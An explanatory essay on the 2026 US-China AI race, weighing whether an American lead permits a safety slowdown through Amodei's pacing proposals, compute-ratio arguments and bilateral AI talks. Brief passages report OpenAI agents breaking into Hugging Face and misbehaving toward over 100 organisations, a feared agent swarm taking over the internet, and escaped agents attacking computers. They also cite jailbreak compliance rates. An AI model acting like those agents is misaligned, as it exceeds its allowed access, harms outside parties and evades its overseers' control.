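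The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* helps explain why a bigger lead can have opposite effects. It treats the lead and the rivals' enmity as independent, but a bigger lead may increase enmity if the follower fears permanent inferiority. On the earlier scale, a four-month lead with an enmity of 0.5 allows the leader a caution of 0.67. If the lead doubles to eight months and enmity also doubles, to 1, the leader's caution is still 0.67, but the follower has more reason to sabotage the leader.

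A large lead is most likely to reduce the pressure to race when the follower can accept losing. It also helps if the follower is too far behind to win by taking big risks, and if the leader doesn't have to keep racing to stay ahead of its closest domestic rivals. A contest over market share or economic growth could meet these conditions, because the follower can adopt the technology later and still benefit.

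The same lead is destabilising when the follower believes it can still stop the leader from gaining permanent control, and that the leader is about to do so. A fast-growing lead is more destabilising than a steady one of the same size, because a country that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to act now.

Some bargains may also depend on the size of the gap. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

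The American lead in 2026 looks closer to the case in which a lead reduces the pressure to race, mainly because the Chinese government has not acted as if AGI would decide the whole competition. As long as that remains true, a larger lead would probably give American developers more room for caution. If Chinese leaders came to share the belief that whoever automates AI research first will dominate the world, the same lead could provoke theft, sabotage or an attack that would end it.

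## What a leading country can do with its margin

A country that is ahead in AI can try to extend its lead, use it to gain wealth and military power, or give some of it up to make AI safer. Proposals for the last option range from a delay of a few weeks to a slowdown of many years. The American lead in models was two to eight months in 2026, which is long enough for some of these proposals but not for others.

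### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American policymakers tighten chip controls, curb distillation and promote American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with an important new ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for advanced AI. American models support most of the world economy, and better cyberdefences make it harder for Chinese hackers to stay inside American networks. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, which extends it and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

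In the other scenario, Washington loosens its controls or leaves the gaps in them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. The companies build these with older chips, which China can spare because it uses American chips at home.

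The second scenario is close to the present, since testers measured a lag of a few months in 2026. Anthropic is therefore mostly warning about what happens if that gap persists while AI becomes more powerful and China adopts it faster. The paper's introduction mentions China overtaking the United States, but the scenario doesn't go that far.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but it cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the earlier formula that allows for improving methods, that ratio gives a lag of 14 months if the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, and 18 months if it halves. Even at the slower rate, a lag of 24 months would require a ratio of 25 to 1. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the curbs on both chips and distillation work.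 The upper end would probably also require Chinese developers to learn American methods much later than they do now.

There is more evidence for Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies stay ahead, but they don't show that a close race makes American companies careless. Game-theoretic models mostly support that second claim, but some also predict that a very large lead will provoke the follower. Anthropic assumes the opposite when it calls an overwhelming American advantage a powerful deterrent.

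The argument is weakest on what democracies would do with their extra time. Nothing in the first scenario makes a company delay a model or a legislature pass a law. The American lead keeps growing, which suggests that nobody is using much of that time.

### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months to make its systems safer and still be well ahead. Six months of safety work would use up most or all of the lead that testers measured in 2026.

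Interest in slowing down grew anyway. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

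Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
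2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already publicly opposed slowing down, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

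*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this rule. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment, while its smaller-scale research continues.

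### How much time these measures buy

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and can use whatever they find in the delayed training run.

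The waiting periods have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence. The table combines these results with Lifland's, on the assumption that companies observe the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
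|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the 126-day figure is for a wait of exactly 60. The delays are modest because a company can continue its research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. All the figures come from one model, so neither set is independent evidence for the other.

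None of these measures provides the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, the waiting period would have to last about six months to postpone superintelligence by a year.

The effect on the American lead is correspondingly small. If the whole country lost three days to China, a four-month lead would shrink by about 2%. In practice it might not shrink at all, because Anthropic's American rivals are free to keep training. A 60-day wait for every American company would matter more, since a 126-day delay would use up an average lead of four months if China did not slow down too.

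Some critics want a much larger slowdown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car, and he first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

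Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any realistic American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. The United States would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. His plan therefore uses the lead as a fallback, whereas in Amodei's 2025 example the lead provides all the time for safety work.

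### Forethought's case that slowing down is affordable

How much the United States can slow its AI research depends on whether its advantage lies in chips or in the few months by which its models are ahead. In his October paper for Forethought, Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do so without losing its lead. He calls this pacing, which means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI widely.

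Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues in four steps that this advantage would survive a research slowdown.

A steadier company might make progress just as fast as one that races and then has to stop after accidents, as OpenAI did in 2026. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace also gives American companies time to protect their models from theft.

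Third, an American developer can match its Chinese counterpart without using all its chips. If it has 3.5 times as much compute, it needs less than a third of that to match a rival that puts everything into research. It could put twice as much compute into research as that rival, extend its lead, and still have over 40% left for safety, security and customers.

The fourth step is about deployment. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could put far more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Parrack suggests it could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

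The 17 to 1 ratio assumes that the United States as a whole spends only as much on research as China does. If five American developers each spent as much on research as all of China, the ratio would be 13 to 1. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the overall American advantage to about 6.5 to 1, and the ratio in the original example becomes 12 to 1. The conclusion holds with either change.

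If American research can run 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack estimates, progress that takes a year at full speed would take 1.9 years at China's speed. By slowing to that speed, the United States could gain about 11 months without letting China catch up. That is just short of the one to two years Amodei wants, and far more than a 14-day wait can provide.

More AI workers can make up for weaker models better in some areas than in others. A country with nine times as many AI workers can do far more ordinary work. In cybersecurity, though, an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and a better model may find flaws that no number of weaker ones would. American companies also run much of their AI for foreign customers, so the government could not simply direct all this capacity to national defence.

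Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail.

#### China pools its compute

A Chinese national project could be much larger than any single Chinese company, while antitrust law and commercial rivalry might keep American companies from combining their efforts. But if China put two thirds of its compute into one project, the largest American developer would still have two to three times as much compute as the project, so it could match the project's research with a third to a half of its chips.

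Pooling would also leave China with less compute for everything else. In the example where the United States has nine units and China has one, China would have a third of a unit left for deployment. If American research used as much compute as the Chinese project, the United States would have about 25 times as much left for deployment. Pooling therefore reduces how far an American developer can slow down but increases the American advantage in deployment.

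#### Export controls fail

This is a more serious problem because the argument depends on the ratio of chips. The ratio would probably not collapse at once, since Chinese developers also have much less money for chips. If it fell from 9 to 4.5, the United States would still have eight times as much compute for deployment as China after matching China's research compute. At 2 to 1, it would have only three times as much and little room for mistakes.

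Slowing research also makes export controls more important. While American methods are improving faster than China's, the United States has some protection if chips leak to China. If it deliberately gives up its faster research, it has only its chips to rely on. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between making deals with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. Parrack's plan would be safer under strict enforcement.

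Amodei also wants to combine pacing with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for this.

#### The United States loses its lead by accident

A government that tried to stay just ahead of China would need to know how good China's best models were, including the unreleased ones. If it underestimated them, it could fall behind without noticing.

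An American developer that fell three months behind could remove its cap and use its extra chips to catch up in a little over three months. But that assumes the two sides' models are about equally useful for research. If the better Chinese model made Chinese research 1.9 times as fast, it would cancel out the American advantage in chips, and the gap would stop closing. The danger of losing the lead by accident is therefore small while humans do most of the research and much greater once AI does it. A cautious government could leave a wider margin as that point approached, but it would then have less time to spend on safety.

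### Would a lead be spent on safety?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not, and this is a strong objection to a complete stop. If American companies halted for six months while China continued at the same pace, a four-month American lead would become a two-month deficit. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

A slowdown would use up less of the American lead if Chinese progress depends on American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. If half of China's progress came from American work and American progress halved for a year, Chinese progress would fall by a quarter, and the American lead would shrink by three months instead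 of six. The true share is unknown, and it would fall if China improved its own research or the United States protected its secrets better.

Other critics doubt that Americans would use a lead for safety at all. The Cairo Review describes a common view in Washington that the first country to build AGI wins. An official who holds this view has no reason to slow down when the lead grows, since a larger lead makes winning look closer. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about Anthropic, which hopes to set an example of responsible development by being at the frontier. He argues that its racing makes other companies race too. Amodei agrees that being ahead speeds up the field, but replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

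In 2026, alarm seems to have mattered more than the size of the American lead in pushing companies toward a slowdown, though it has so far produced only a short delay at one company. The July statement appeared in the same month as Moonshot's Kimi K3, when the lead looked unusually small, and Amodei's main reasons were a dangerous accident and faster progress. The American lead in chips may still have helped by making it seem that companies could slow down without falling behind.

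### The US-China talks of 2026

If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to give up any lead it had. After the May summit in Beijing, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China calls it the "AI Dialogue" but describes its purpose in almost the same words in its list of outcomes, published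 in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

An incident channel could be useful if, for example, one country's agents escaped and began attacking computers in the other. A prompt warning might keep the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also relies on each side to report its own accidents, so it cannot show whether a rival has stopped training a model.

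Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

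The two leaders still disagreed about AI rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips also remained in dispute. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

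The announced agreements do not limit how fast either country may develop AI, how much compute it may use, or which models it may release. They make it easier for the two governments to talk in a crisis and could lead to stronger agreements, but they give neither side a reason to expect the other to slow down.

### Does a lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because China would then have more to gain from cooperating and less hope of winning. But a country far behind may see an agreement to slow down as an agreement to stay behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should therefore be prepared to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

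Chip controls could serve as such a threat, but a threat works as leverage only if the United States is willing to withdraw it in return for something. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking coordination on safety. China would then slow its research without getting more chips, which makes the offer less attractive. Loosening the controls would make the offer more attractive but weaken the advantage that allows the United States to slow down.

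The form of the limit also matters. In the example where the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, if both countries halved their compute, the United States would keep its nine-to-one advantage. If both instead capped research at half a unit, they would have equal compute for research, and the United States would still have 17 times as much for deployment. The United States would lose most of its research advantage under the second kind of deal, but by Parrack's reasoning it could accept that loss. China would no longer be held in second place in research, though it might well object to the imbalance in deployment.

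Such a cap would be hard to verify, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers one day and run experiments the next, and satellite images would not reveal the change. Amodei thinks the key to checking any commitment to slow down is having evaluators inside the companies. An agreement between the two countries would require both to accept comparable inspection of their developers. A large American lead might make China more willing to negotiate but less willing to let inspectors in, since it would fear revealing how far behind it was or how it makes up for its shortage of chips.
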